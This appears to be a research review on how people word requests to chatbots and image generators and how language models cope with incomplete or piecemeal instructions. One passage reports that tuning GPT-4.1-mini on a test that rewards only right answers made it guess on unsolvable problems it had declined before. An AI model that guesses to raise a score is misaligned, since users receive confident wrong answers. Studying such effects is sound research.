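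Each term is a percentage of the words. Formal language in this sense is explicit, while casual language relies more on words like "this" and "it," whose meaning depends on context. The formal script scored 47.5 and the casual one 40.5. Phone conversations score about 36 and informational writing about 61, so the scripts weren't far apart.

The chatbot asked 156 people how often they flossed, what got in the way, and what could help them floss every day. Both versions asked the same questions and differed only in the text around them. Two coders who didn't know which version each person had used rated how specific the obstacle was and how easy the proposed solution would be to act on. "I forget to do it regularly" got a middle mark for specificity, while an answer explaining that the writer hid the floss from a child and then had trouble finding it got the top mark.

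Of the 112 people who didn't already floss daily, those who used the formal chatbot gave answers that were more specific (p = .037) and easier to act on (p = .039), mainly because fewer of their answers were useless. Both results pass the usual .05 threshold but not the stricter .025 that researchers often apply for two tests. The evidence was stronger when the analysis included only answers the coders had agreed on from the start (p = .006 and p = .002), but this left out the answers that were hardest to rate.

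Answers to the formal chatbot were more specific than answers to the casual one but no longer, at about 20 words in each group. Ratings of the chatbot's competence were nearly identical, so there is no sign that the formal style worked by making it seem more able. People found the casual chatbot warmer but gave it less specific answers. Cox suggests that formality may have led people to put in more effort. They may also have matched the formal script's more explicit language, much as Dunn and Cai's participants matched their partner's level of detail.

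### Conversations with working chatbots

The partners in these experiments followed scripts, but two studies looked at open-ended conversations with language models. In Dombi and colleagues' study, the average conversation grew from 344 words over 30 turns on the first day to 439 words over 37 turns on the second and 439 words over 39 turns on the third. That is about 11 or 12 words per turn each day, counting both sides. Participants talked with the bot for longer, but there is no sign that they put more into each message.

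Dombi and colleagues suggest that people who see a chatbot as more human-like assume they share more common ground with it and adapt to it less. This is close to the idea that people are vaguer with human-like assistants, but Dombi and colleagues didn't ask participants how human-like the bot seemed. Their suggestion also conflicts with Peña and colleagues' finding that people took more account of a computer when they saw it as a partner.

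*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) used far more data, with thousands of real ChatGPT conversations in each of eight languages. It measured linguistic accommodation, the tendency to adapt one's language to the other party's. For any feature, such as negation, the score is the probability that a reply contains it when the previous message did, minus the probability that any reply contains it. If 40% of a user's replies contain a negation overall, but 48% do when the assistant has just used one, the score is 0.08.

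The English-speaking users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another. Their average adaptation score was .035 for function words such as articles and pronouns, compared with .020 to .036 in two collections of human conversation. For common nouns, they scored .141, compared with .103 to .132 for people talking to people. ChatGPT adapted to its users much more than they adapted to it, scoring .068 for function words and .442 for nouns.

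Blevins proposes that once a model's language passes a threshold of coherence, people adapt to it largely unconsciously, as they would to a person. If so, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in the data, may already have passed that threshold, and greater fluency would change people's wording little. But the study didn't include a less fluent model for comparison, so it couldn't test this idea. It also measured only which words people used, not how much information they gave.

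None of these studies uses a current assistant to test the full sequence, in which fluent language leads people to think the assistant understands more and they then make less complete requests. A study that did so would need to vary only the fluency of the answers, measure what people then believed about the assistant, and count how many of their requirements they included in their next request. It would also need a task in which the missing details are less obvious than a second square on the screen.

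### Why telling a chatbot secrets is different

Human-like behavior can make people reveal more about themselves, but that doesn't necessarily mean it makes their requests fuller. Cox reviews a study by Lee and colleagues in which people told a mental health chatbot more when it shared things about itself. Other research found that small talk increased both rapport and disclosure. But people can also open up for reasons other than a chatbot seeming human. Applicants in high-stakes job interviews were more willing to confide in a serious, assertive chatbot than in a warm, cheerful one. In another experiment, people were more willing to give information to a chatbot than to a human because they thought a machine would handle it more securely.

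In Cox's own test of disclosure, it made no difference whether a chatbot's style was formal or casual. Cox showed 187 people a screenshot of a chatbot that helps customers find life insurance, and asked how likely they would be to give it their income, credit score or medical history. Their willingness depended most on what the chatbot asked for, averaging 5.2 for income, 4.4 for credit score and 3.5 for medical history on a scale of 1 to 7. When the chatbot asked for medical history, people rated the formal version as more competent than the casual one (5.40 against 4.56), but they were no more willing to answer it. These were stated intentions, since nobody had to hand over any information.

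Disclosing personal information is different from stating a task's requirements. When a chatbot asks for someone's medical history, the person knows what information is needed and has to decide whether sharing it is safe and comfortable. A parent planning a trip must first realize that someone's use of a wheelchair is relevant. Greater trust may make the parent more willing to mention it, but won't help them think of it. A human-like assistant could even make the parent less likely to mention the wheelchair, if the parent assumes the assistant will ask about access when that matters.

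Reminding people of what they have already said also has mixed effects. In a three-week study, Cox had 169 people talk to a chatbot about flossing. With some of them, the chatbot quoted or paraphrased their answers from earlier sessions. Both versions seemed more intelligent and engaging than one that never mentioned earlier sessions, but quoting also raised privacy concerns.

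## Whether people say less to more capable assistants

The best experiments on capability, as opposed to fluency, suggest that people say more when a system gets better. Those experiments used image generators, which don't hold a conversation. Researchers have also compared messages to an AI with messages to a person, and companies have compared chatbot queries with web searches, but those comparisons involve many differences besides capability.

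### Messages to a person and to an AI

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared what customers wrote to human agents with what they wrote to a chatbot built on a large language model. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality and 5.3% higher on grammar. They also scored 1.4% higher on vocabulary variety, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = .038 in a set of six tests).

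Customers were blunter with the chatbot but apparently gave it just as much information. Messages to human agents scored 0.5% lower on informativeness (whether they gave detailed information relevant to solving the problem) and 0.5% lower on clarity (whether the request was clear or vague). Chance could easily explain both differences (p = .54 and p = .40).

Zhang and Yu illustrate the difference in style with a polite request for help finding flights and hotels in Paris next month, which a model rewrote as "paris next month. flights hotels?" The rewrite drops the greeting and full sentences but keeps the destination, the month and the two things to book. When Zhang and Yu had a model rewrite the roughest real chatbot messages in the more polished style people use with human agents, a system that sorted messages by what the customer wanted became 1.9% less accurate.

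These customers weren't randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human agent, so the two groups may have had different problems. The paper describes messages to the chatbot as shorter, but its results table includes no measure of length. A message can also be rated as clear and still leave out a needed detail.

Zhang and Yu summarize an earlier field study of chat services that combine bots with human staff. Customers who knew that a human was involved wrote longer messages and more complex sentences than those who didn't, mainly because they cared about the impression they made. They also used more function words, such as "the" and "of," for each content word, so the difference in content was smaller than the difference in length. The extra words may have been courtesy rather than detail.

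For long projects, people seem to write more to an AI than to a person. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers to imagine handing a new team member a project lasting a few months. Each spent 20 minutes describing the project for a human colleague and 20 minutes for an AI, and the researchers varied which came first. The descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

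Participants said they didn't trust an AI to work out what they meant. One, who was planning a home renovation, listed the city departments and other sources that the AI should consult, but expected a person hired for the job to know where to look. Another worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was competent and ran on the latest models, which at the time included GPT-5, but this didn't persuade them that they could leave things out.

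Apart from distrust, they also wrote more because they thought an AI could read almost any amount of material, while a colleague's attention was scarce and overloading it would be rude. One said they wouldn't give a person 5,000 files. These two reasons predict different responses to a better assistant. If it became better at inferring what people want, they could write less, but if it could use more background material, they might give it more.

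Some of the additional text described how the AI should work rather than the result it should produce. Seven participants set rules for when it should stop and report back. One copied the whole description written for the colleague and added instructions to report daily, ask when uncertain, avoid assumptions and be creative, which made the AI's version longer but described the project in no more detail. The human versions also included things an AI doesn't need, such as why the project was exciting.

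All 16 participants were experienced AI users who worked at the same institution as the researchers, and nobody carried out the projects to see which description worked better. The results needn't conflict with those from customer service. A customer who leaves out an order number can supply it a few seconds later, but someone who hands over weeks of work may not discover a misunderstanding until much of it is done. Petridis and colleagues found that this risk made people try to prevent errors in advance. Neither study shows what people would do if the same AI became more capable.

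### The same task with a weaker and a stronger model

Jahani and colleagues tested that directly in two experiments with 3,750 people, who wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts before drawing, and didn't tell participants which one they were using. All three had the same interface, so participants could judge a model only by its pictures, not by its name or how it talked.

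In the first experiment, run in December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce one of 15 target images as closely as possible. In the second, run in the summer of 2025, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief. One brief described a family-owned brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. Participants knew that the models kept no memory of earlier prompts, so each prompt had to contain all the instructions for the image.

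People using DALL-E 3 wrote longer prompts than people using DALL-E 2, by 24% in the copying task and 24.7% in the logo task. In the copying task, the gap grew over successive attempts. DALL-E 3 users tended to keep and refine their previous prompt, while DALL-E 2 users changed theirs more between attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the words for both models (48% and 49% in the copying task), which suggests that the longer prompts contained more description, not just filler.

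Longer prompts don't necessarily produce better pictures, so Jahani and colleagues replayed prompts written for one model on the other. Let Q(D, P) be the average quality when model D receives prompts P. D2 and D3 are the two models, and P2 and P3 are the prompts that people wrote while using them. The gain from the upgrade then splits into two parts:

Model effect = Q(D3, P2) − Q(D2, P2)

Prompting effect = Q(D3, P3) − Q(D3, P2)

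The model effect is what users would gain if they kept writing the same prompts, and the prompting effect is what they gain by changing them. Because users were randomly assigned to models, a difference between the two sets of prompts should reflect the model and not the kind of person using it.

The researchers measured quality differently in each task. For copying, a neural network converted the target and the generated picture into lists of numbers representing their content and appearance, and the score was the similarity between the lists. The researchers averaged this score over ten pictures per prompt because the same prompt can produce different results. For logos, a language model chose the better design in almost 21 million pairs, and a statistical model converted these choices into a strength score.

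| Task | Total gain from DALL-E 3 | Model effect | Prompting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an image | 0.0164 | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.0079 (48%) |
| Designing a logo | 0.8075 | 0.748 (93%) | 0.0577 (7%) |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because the researchers estimated each effect separately. The two scales aren't comparable, but in standard deviations, the total gain was about 0.19 for copying and 0.57 for logos.

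In the copying task, nearly half the gain came from better prompts. But the same prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, where they scored only 0.0020 higher than the prompts written for it (p = .56). So if the calculation changed the prompts before the model, the prompts would account for only about 12% of the gain. The added description was valuable because the stronger model could act on it. Similarly, a parent has little reason to mention step-free access until the assistant can search for it.

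People designing logos wrote almost a quarter more for DALL-E 3, but the effect of their prompting was small and could be due to chance (p = .10). Unlike a target image, a logo brief doesn't determine which details are right, since many different logos could satisfy it. Logo quality is also hard to measure. When Jahani and colleagues asked people to compare about 19,000 pairs of images, the raters often disagreed about which was better.

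The copying task therefore gives the stronger evidence that people left out less. Its longer prompts produced closer matches to a fixed target when the model stayed the same, so they probably included more of the relevant details. For the logos, counting the required elements in each prompt would be a more direct test than counting words.

Details added by a model can make a prompt longer and more specific but move it further from what the user wanted. In the third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without the user's knowledge, usually by adding detail. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage in the copying task, because the additions often didn't fit the picture the user was trying to match. For logos, rewriting made no significant difference.

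The experiments covered one upgrade between models that are now old, during a single session. Participants also had a bonus as a reason to try hard. Without it, some might have put in less work and accepted the same quality, which is consistent with the formula for prompting effort. An assistant that remembers the conversation also lets people start with a rough request and add to it, so they have less reason to put everything in one message.

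### What Midjourney users changed after an upgrade

People also wrote longer prompts when nobody was paying them a bonus. In *Learning to Prompt*, Lin (2025) studied 500 regular users of Midjourney, an image generator whose users type their prompts in a public chat channel. Lin compared the 50 prompts each user had written before version 4 was released in November 2022 with the 50 they wrote afterward. The average prompt was 19.59 words before the release and grew by 3.28 words, or about 17%.

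About a third of that growth came from words such as "a" and "the." Version 4 was better at understanding ordinary sentences, so people who used to write "cat, blue shirt" could write "a cat wearing a blue shirt," which is three words longer but adds no detail about the shirt. The other 2.20 words were content words, so people also seem to have described more of what they wanted.

However, they used "realistic" and "detailed" less often, because version 4 made pictures more realistic and detailed by default. They used more words for colors and photographic effects, such as "shutter speed," because the new version followed those words better. An upgrade can therefore make one detail unnecessary and another worth giving. If an assistant starts showing total prices automatically, the parent can stop asking for them. If it can also now search by walking distance, the parent has a new reason to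 say how far the children can walk.

Users who want what the new version does by default can drop "detailed" from a prompt without making it less complete, but someone who wants a rough sketch now has to ask for one. A change in defaults therefore changes which requests are underspecified, even if their wording stays the same.

Unlike the DALL-E participants, Midjourney users knew about the upgrade. They shared lists of styles and artists' names that each version recognized, so they may have responded to what others said about version 4 as well as to its pictures. They also had more experience when they wrote the later prompts. Gradual learning probably doesn't explain the whole change, though, because the number of content words jumped as soon as the new version came out.

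Lin also replayed prompts across versions, using the final prompts from 1,000 sessions with version 3 and 1,000 with version 4. GPT-4o described the resulting pictures, and software converted the descriptions into vectors. Lin then measured how far changing the prompts or the image software moved the pictures from the typical old result toward the new one. The prompts alone accounted for 73% of the shift, the image software alone for 20%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 7%.

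This 73% isn't comparable to the 48% for copying with DALL-E, because it measures how much the pictures changed, not how much they improved. It probably also overstates how far people adapted to the upgrade. Lin matched each old prompt with a new one on a similar subject, so the two prompts might be for different pictures of robots. Those prompts would differ even if the software stayed the same, and the calculation counts that difference as part of the effect of prompts. The changes in users' vocabulary are better evidence that they adapted.

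### Search boxes and chatbots

People learned to use keywords with search engines, and chatbots seem to be leading them to write more. According to Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.*, the average query in AI Mode, the company's conversational search service, is three times as long as a traditional search. Mohan, a Google vice president, cites internal U.S. search data from April 2025 to May 2026 for the same figure. Google had earlier said that the first testers' queries were two to three times the usual length.

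Amazon describes a similar change among users of Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant rebuilt around large language models. It says people have moved from simple, formulaic requests to more complex ones and interact with the assistant more than twice as much overall. These are companies' accounts of their own products, and complex requests can still be incomplete. But these accounts don't support the idea that people say less to a better assistant.

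They are still weak evidence about capability, because people ask the two services different questions. Someone who wants a weather forecast may use ordinary search, and someone comparing schools may choose AI Mode. Google also reports growth in both short and long AI Mode queries, which the average doesn't show. More than one in six AI Mode queries include speech, an image or other non-text input. A query that pairs a photo of a broken hinge with "what is this part?" has few words but may contain everything the assistant needs.

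Search Engine Land's *Google Ads data shows query length shift post-AI Mode* reports that the move from short keywords to longer, conversational searches has also accelerated, based on data through August 2026. Its author suspects that people are carrying habits from ChatGPT and similar tools back to the search box. If so, search is not a fixed baseline for comparison with chat, and the gap between the two could shrink even while people give more detail in both.

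A longer query can still leave out important details. One of Google's example queries is for a three-day trip to Rio with local food, must-see sights and hidden gems away from the crowds. It is much more detailed than "Rio itinerary," but it omits the dates, the budget and who is traveling. An assistant needs more information than a search engine because it makes choices that a search engine leaves to the user, so a query three times as long could still omit a larger share of what the assistant needs.

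### How prompts change with practice

People also change their prompts as they see how a system responds. Lin found that Midjourney users typically added words as they worked on a picture. One user asked for a close-up of a book cover on a rainy beach, then laid the book in the sand, added an hourglass, and finally made the hourglass small. The last prompt was more detailed than the first, but the user may not have thought of the hourglass until they saw the earlier pictures.

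To estimate how much this feedback helps, Lin built a mathematical model of how people choose their next prompt and fitted it to landscape pictures. In a simulation, users who had to follow a fixed list of prompts regardless of the pictures needed 313% more prompts to reach the same final one. Starting with an incomplete request can therefore be sensible when each attempt is quick and inexpensive, as with Midjourney, where a picture took less than a minute on average and cost less than ten cents. The same approach works for a draft itinerary but not for a nonrefundable booking.

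However, more than half of all Midjourney sessions contained only one prompt. Some of these users got what they wanted straight away, and others probably gave up. It is hard to distinguish the two groups from a log of prompts, so judging from the sessions in which people refined a picture may lead us to overestimate how often users fill in what they first left out.

People can write shorter messages later in a conversation because chatbots remember what came earlier. In a small usability study of chatbots on company websites, nine people began with short but grammatical requests, then cut their follow-ups down to keywords as they came to trust the bot to understand. A brief follow-up can still be clear when the rest of the request is already on the screen, as when someone asks "with parking?" after seeing a list of hotels. The page someone is reading may also supply missing details. A user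 looking at a stroller can ask "does this fold?" without naming it, but only if the chatbot knows what is on the page. Kenderova, Rosala and Kohler (2026), in *10 Guidelines for Designing Your Site's AI Chatbots*, advise designers to have a chatbot quickly signal that it knows what the user is looking at.

Very short prompts can also be a sign of inexperience. Willison's *The 6 Types of Conversations with Generative AI* describes an early study by the design consultancy Nielsen Norman Group in which 18 people kept diaries of their chatbot use for two weeks. Prompts with just a few keywords, like searches, often came from people new to chatbots. As these people learn they can write in full sentences, their first messages may get longer, even as their follow-ups get shorter.

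Averaging all of a person's messages would mix these two changes and might show no change. To find out whether experience makes requests more complete, researchers would have to follow the same people over months and look at opening requests and follow-ups separately. They would also have to count a detail as given if it appeared anywhere earlier in the conversation.

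## What requests leave out and how models fill the gaps

Long and short requests both leave things unsaid, and models usually guess what is missing. Their guesses are often right, but they vary with the model and the wording of the prompt, and users can't always tell that a model has guessed.

### What people leave out

The parent who typed "Plan a cheap trip for my family next weekend" left out at least five kinds of detail. The goal is unclear, because the parent might want to rest or to tire the children out. One constraint, "cheap", is vague, and another, step-free access, is missing. The parent didn't specify the audience, and a plan for a child to follow would look different from one for the driver. The parent also didn't specify a format, such as a short list or an hourly schedule, or give context such as the home city and the children's ages.

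Figures exist for only some of these. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its assistant, Claude, and records whether users did certain things at any point in each one. Users told Claude how they wanted it to work with them, for example by asking it to challenge their assumptions, in only 30% of conversations. People who had Claude make something, such as a document or an app, were more likely than others to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5 points) and provide examples (13.4 points). These figures don't show how many requests lacked something important, because a casual question, for instance, may not need a format.

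*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who had to reproduce complete instructions through a chat interface revealed everything only 34% of the time, but the study it cites measured something else. That study, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), gave people multiple-choice questions in math, physics and ethics and had them use a chatbot to find the answers, with copying and pasting disabled. The 34% is the share of conversations in which the person's first real prompt closely restated the question, the chatbot answered, and the person submitted that answer.

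The other 66% would therefore include anyone who typed out the whole question but rejected the chatbot's answer. It would also include anyone who did half of a calculation alone and asked only about the rest, which isn't really an omission. The share of people who gave the chatbot the full question was probably higher than 34%.

The experiment does show that omissions can lead to wrong answers. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people ended up with the wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o, given the full text, had answered correctly 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong one in 21%. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first prompt didn't closely restate the question. People often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving critical information out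 of a math problem.

### Guessing, hedging and looking for context

An assistant that answers the parent's request without asking questions could pick the most typical reading and plan two nights at a lake for a family of two adults and two children that has a car. Many families would find that close enough, but a single parent with three children and no car would have to start again.

The assistant could instead hedge by offering a lake, a city and a campsite, each with and without a car. This suits more families, but the parent has to read six plans, and none may be step-free. *SeDT* (2026) uses "hedge" for a different response, a vague answer that avoids committing to any reading. Here, such an answer might be "Many nearby towns offer affordable fun for all ages", which is unlikely to be wrong but doesn't help the parent plan a weekend.

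An assistant with a memory of earlier conversations or access to a calendar could look there for the missing details. A saved address would supply the departure city, and a question last month about ramps might reveal the wheelchair. Memory can recover facts about this particular family that a typical reading can't, but it can also mislead, since the ramp may have been for a grandparent who isn't coming. An assistant will often combine these methods, taking the city from memory and guessing the rest.

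### What models do without being told

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often the typical guess is right. They studied the standing instructions developers write for an application, such as a trip advisor, rather than single requests from users. Those instructions have to work across many conversations, while a user needs only one good answer and can object to a bad one.

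The researchers drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They drew on published prompts, a model's suggestions about what might go wrong, and mistakes in sample outputs. Three people reviewed the candidates, and the researchers kept those that at least one reviewer thought were important.

The researchers treated each list of 20 requirements as a circle and put ten neighboring ones in each prompt, starting at a different point each time, so that each requirement was left out of half the prompts. Short programs or a language model then checked each output against all 20 requirements. In a sample that people also checked, the language model's judgments matched theirs 95.6% of the time on average.

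The three models tested (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) reliably met unstated requirements in 41.1% of cases, where "reliably" means at least 98% of the time. Leaving a requirement out reduced how often models met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

Among unstated requirements, models reliably met 70.7% of those about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply in certain situations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the format requirements are so widely wanted that developers have trained models to meet them by default. A reminder about visas is conditional because it matters only for international travel. The wheelchair creates a similar requirement. Most families don't need step-free access, so a model that plans for the typical family will ignore it.

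The stronger model, o3-mini, guessed only somewhat better overall, at 44.7%. Developers also seem to be poor judges of what a prompt needs to state, since models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when the prompt left them out.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may not keep doing so when the prompt or the model changes. How often a model met a requirement depended on what else was in the prompt, and varied more than twice as much when the requirement was unstated. The researchers also compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates left behavior stable or improved it. But performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

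The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text might not have been testing for it and could easily have missed the change.

Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt lists many of them, so stating everything doesn't fully solve the problem. In this test, GPT-4o and Llama met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted, but others were met less often for no obvious reason. Llama, for instance, became 63.9% less likely to mention transportation options.

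People should still state the requirements that matter, because leaving one out makes a model less likely to meet it, but they can omit what the model would do anyway. Yang and colleagues built a program that tried different subsets of the requirements and kept the one that gave the best results. Its prompts were 41% to 45% shorter than the originals and met 3.8% more requirements on average. For travel advice, the prompts were also much shorter, but the score rose only from 80.3% to 81.0%.

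The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle longer lists. More capable models may also guess better, but they will still lack facts that nobody has mentioned, such as someone's use of a wheelchair.

### When details arrive one at a time

People often start with a rough request and add details as they go, which is sensible under the principle of least collaborative effort. Laban and colleagues tested whether models can work this way. They took complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into "shards", each with one piece of information. In one math problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting in later messages.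 A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours, but the correct answer is five.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which detail to reveal next and fitting it into the conversation. The researchers didn't tell the models being tested that the first message would be incomplete. They tested 15 models on 600 instructions in more than 200,000 conversations, covering six tasks that included writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents.

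Models scored 39% lower on average, in relative terms, when the instructions came in pieces. The researchers also describe the drop as a fall from 90% to 65%. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, fell from 97.3% to 43.8% on database queries and from 90.2% to 64.3% on math. Rewording the instructions explains little of the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a bulleted list in a single message.

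A lower average can mean that a model has become less able to do the task or that it does the task less consistently. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, scored every run from 0 to 100, and calculated two measures:

Aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

Unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

They then averaged each measure over all the instructions. Suppose two models each succeed in 60% of their runs on ten instructions. The first always solves six of them and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last one, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. The second model can solve more of the instructions, but not reliably.

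Most of the loss was in reliability. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so that good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Reducing the randomness in the models' output didn't solve this. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was still around 30 with split instructions, compared with about 3 with complete ones. A poor result at the end of a long conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

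The main cause seems to be early guessing. Models offered full solutions before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their earlier answers even when new details contradicted them. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across just two messages caused the problem. Translation was an exception. Quality stayed about the same when the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, because new sentences didn't require changes to the earlier translations. The family trip is more like the snowball problem. The destination, hotel and timetable may all have to change if the parent mentions in the fourth message that they have no car.

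Laban and colleagues think their test probably understates the problem, because their simulated user always supplies every necessary detail eventually and real people may not. The test could also overstate the problem, because the simulated user's job was to reveal the next detail, whereas a parent who saw a wrong assumption might object at once.

### Newer models and attempts at a fix

Models from 2026 still have this weakness. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models and scored them from 0 to 1.

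| Model | Drop in score when instructions came in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .137 |
| Grok 4.5 | .164 |
| GPT-4o | .193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .211 |
| Qwen3-14B | .224 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped less than that of the much older GPT-4o, which suggests some progress. But its drop shouldn't be compared directly with the earlier results. Laban and colleagues' scores for GPT-4o imply a larger drop, about .28, so the newer test seems to have been easier for the same model. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so doing a task well and piecing together its instructions are partly separate skills.

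Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies make its later ones worse. They replayed the user's side of finished conversations but replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged." On pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 50.9% of the failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of the successful ones into failures. Because many more conversations had succeeded than failed, the benefit was smaller than those percentages suggest, and the average score across all tasks rose by only .027. Scores rose by .223 when the model had to call software functions but fell by .133 when it had to write code. Earlier replies can evidently contain useful work as well as bad guesses, so deleting all of them isn't a good general solution.

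Giving a model documents to consult doesn't remove the problem either. In the question-answering tests in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest with both complete and split questions, but it still scored 5.4 points lower on average when the questions were split. These two studies didn't include the strongest models released in late 2026, which may do better.

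Several groups have reduced the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) found a large gap even in a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2, and narrowed it by rewriting the scattered details as one explicit request before the model answered. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running summary instead of rereading the whole conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold off answering in early turns and then answer as they would a complete request, and reports that this can close most of the gap. The weakness therefore looks more like something training can change than a limit on what models can do. All three methods depend on the user eventually supplying the missing details.

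### Whether models notice a gap

If the user never supplies a detail, the model has to detect that it's missing. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, gave GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B complete and incomplete versions of the same prompts. Scores were 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points higher with the complete prompts. The researchers also recorded how often the models abstained from answering the incomplete ones.

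| Task | GPT-4.1-mini: points lost | GPT-4.1-mini: abstained | Qwen3 32B: points lost | Qwen3 32B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 95.3 | 94.6% | 91.3 | 62.3% |
| Multiple-choice math | 69.3 | 57.4% | 42.3 | 22.8% |
| Coding | 43.1 | 0% | 41.8 | 0% |
| Medical questions | 10.9 | 2.1% | 13.5 | 7.4% |

The largest loss in score is the least worrying. GPT-4.1-mini scored close to zero on the incomplete word problems because it declined to answer 94.6% of them, and declining earned no credit. Declining is the right response to a problem that can't be solved as written.

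In coding and medicine, the models almost always answered incomplete prompts instead of abstaining. Richter and colleagues think this is because those prompts looked complete enough to attempt. GPT-4.1-mini still got 87.7% of the incomplete medical questions right, but it rarely abstained on the rest. The abstention rates may understate how often models detected missing information, since a model can also state an assumption and continue.

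Attempts to improve a model's score can make it less cautious. Richter and colleagues used an automatic tool to add better general instructions to the incomplete word problems. GPT-4.1-mini then declined only 15.8% of them, down from 94.6%, but its accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 1.2%. It now gave wrong answers to most of the problems it had previously declined. Developers who tune a model on a test that counts only right answers can make it guess more without making it more accurate.

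Giving people better guidance on writing prompts may help more. The researchers generated checklists for each task, such as one that reminds people asking for code to say whether the order of a list matters. Prompts written with these checklists scored 15.5 to 81.7 points higher on average than those written without them. However, a language model that could see the reference answers wrote the prompts. Real users know things the model doesn't but have no answer key, and the researchers haven't yet tried the checklists with them.

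### When a guess helps and when it stays hidden

Guessing works well when most people want the same thing and a mistake is easy to see and fix. If the parent gets a table but would have preferred a list, one more message fixes it, and answering a question about format would have taken just as long. Guessing is much riskier when a need is unusual, when the user can't tell from the result that anything is wrong, or when someone acts on the result before finding out. The need for step-free access meets all three conditions if the parent books a nonrefundable hotel before learning that it has no such access.

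An average score can hide this difference. An assistant that assumes nobody uses a wheelchair will be right for most families and look accurate in a test, but it will fail almost every family that includes a wheelchair user. These families also have the most to lose from a plan that looks finished, because a generic plan is less likely to work for them.

Some evidence suggests that people check work less when it looks finished. When Claude had made something such as a document or an app, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question its reasoning (3.1 points), even though they had given it more direction. Anthropic suggests that polished output may make further questions seem unnecessary. It also notes that users may have tested the work outside the chat, or that accuracy may have mattered less for those tasks. The data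 don't show which of these explanations is right, or whether the users who checked less got worse results.

An assistant can make its guesses easier to check by listing them. "I've assumed two adults, two children and a car" takes a few seconds to read, and the parent can correct any part of it. But the assistant can list only the assumptions it has identified, so if it never considered access when it chose the hotel, access won't be on the list.

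## Why models seldom ask and how they are trained to ask

Language models have seldom asked about gaps in a user's instructions, partly because the usual preference training favors a confident guess over a question. Researchers have since changed what the training rewards. The resulting models ask better questions, but they are still poor at judging whether to ask at all.

### How often models ask

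The early counts come from models that are now obsolete. In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues took 300 conversations in which one person taught English, supported someone in distress or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each of that person's messages, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act.

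The gap between people and GPT-3.5 depended on the setting. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%, while people asked for clarification in 3% and GPT-3.5 never did. In teaching, both asked follow-up questions about 12% of the time.

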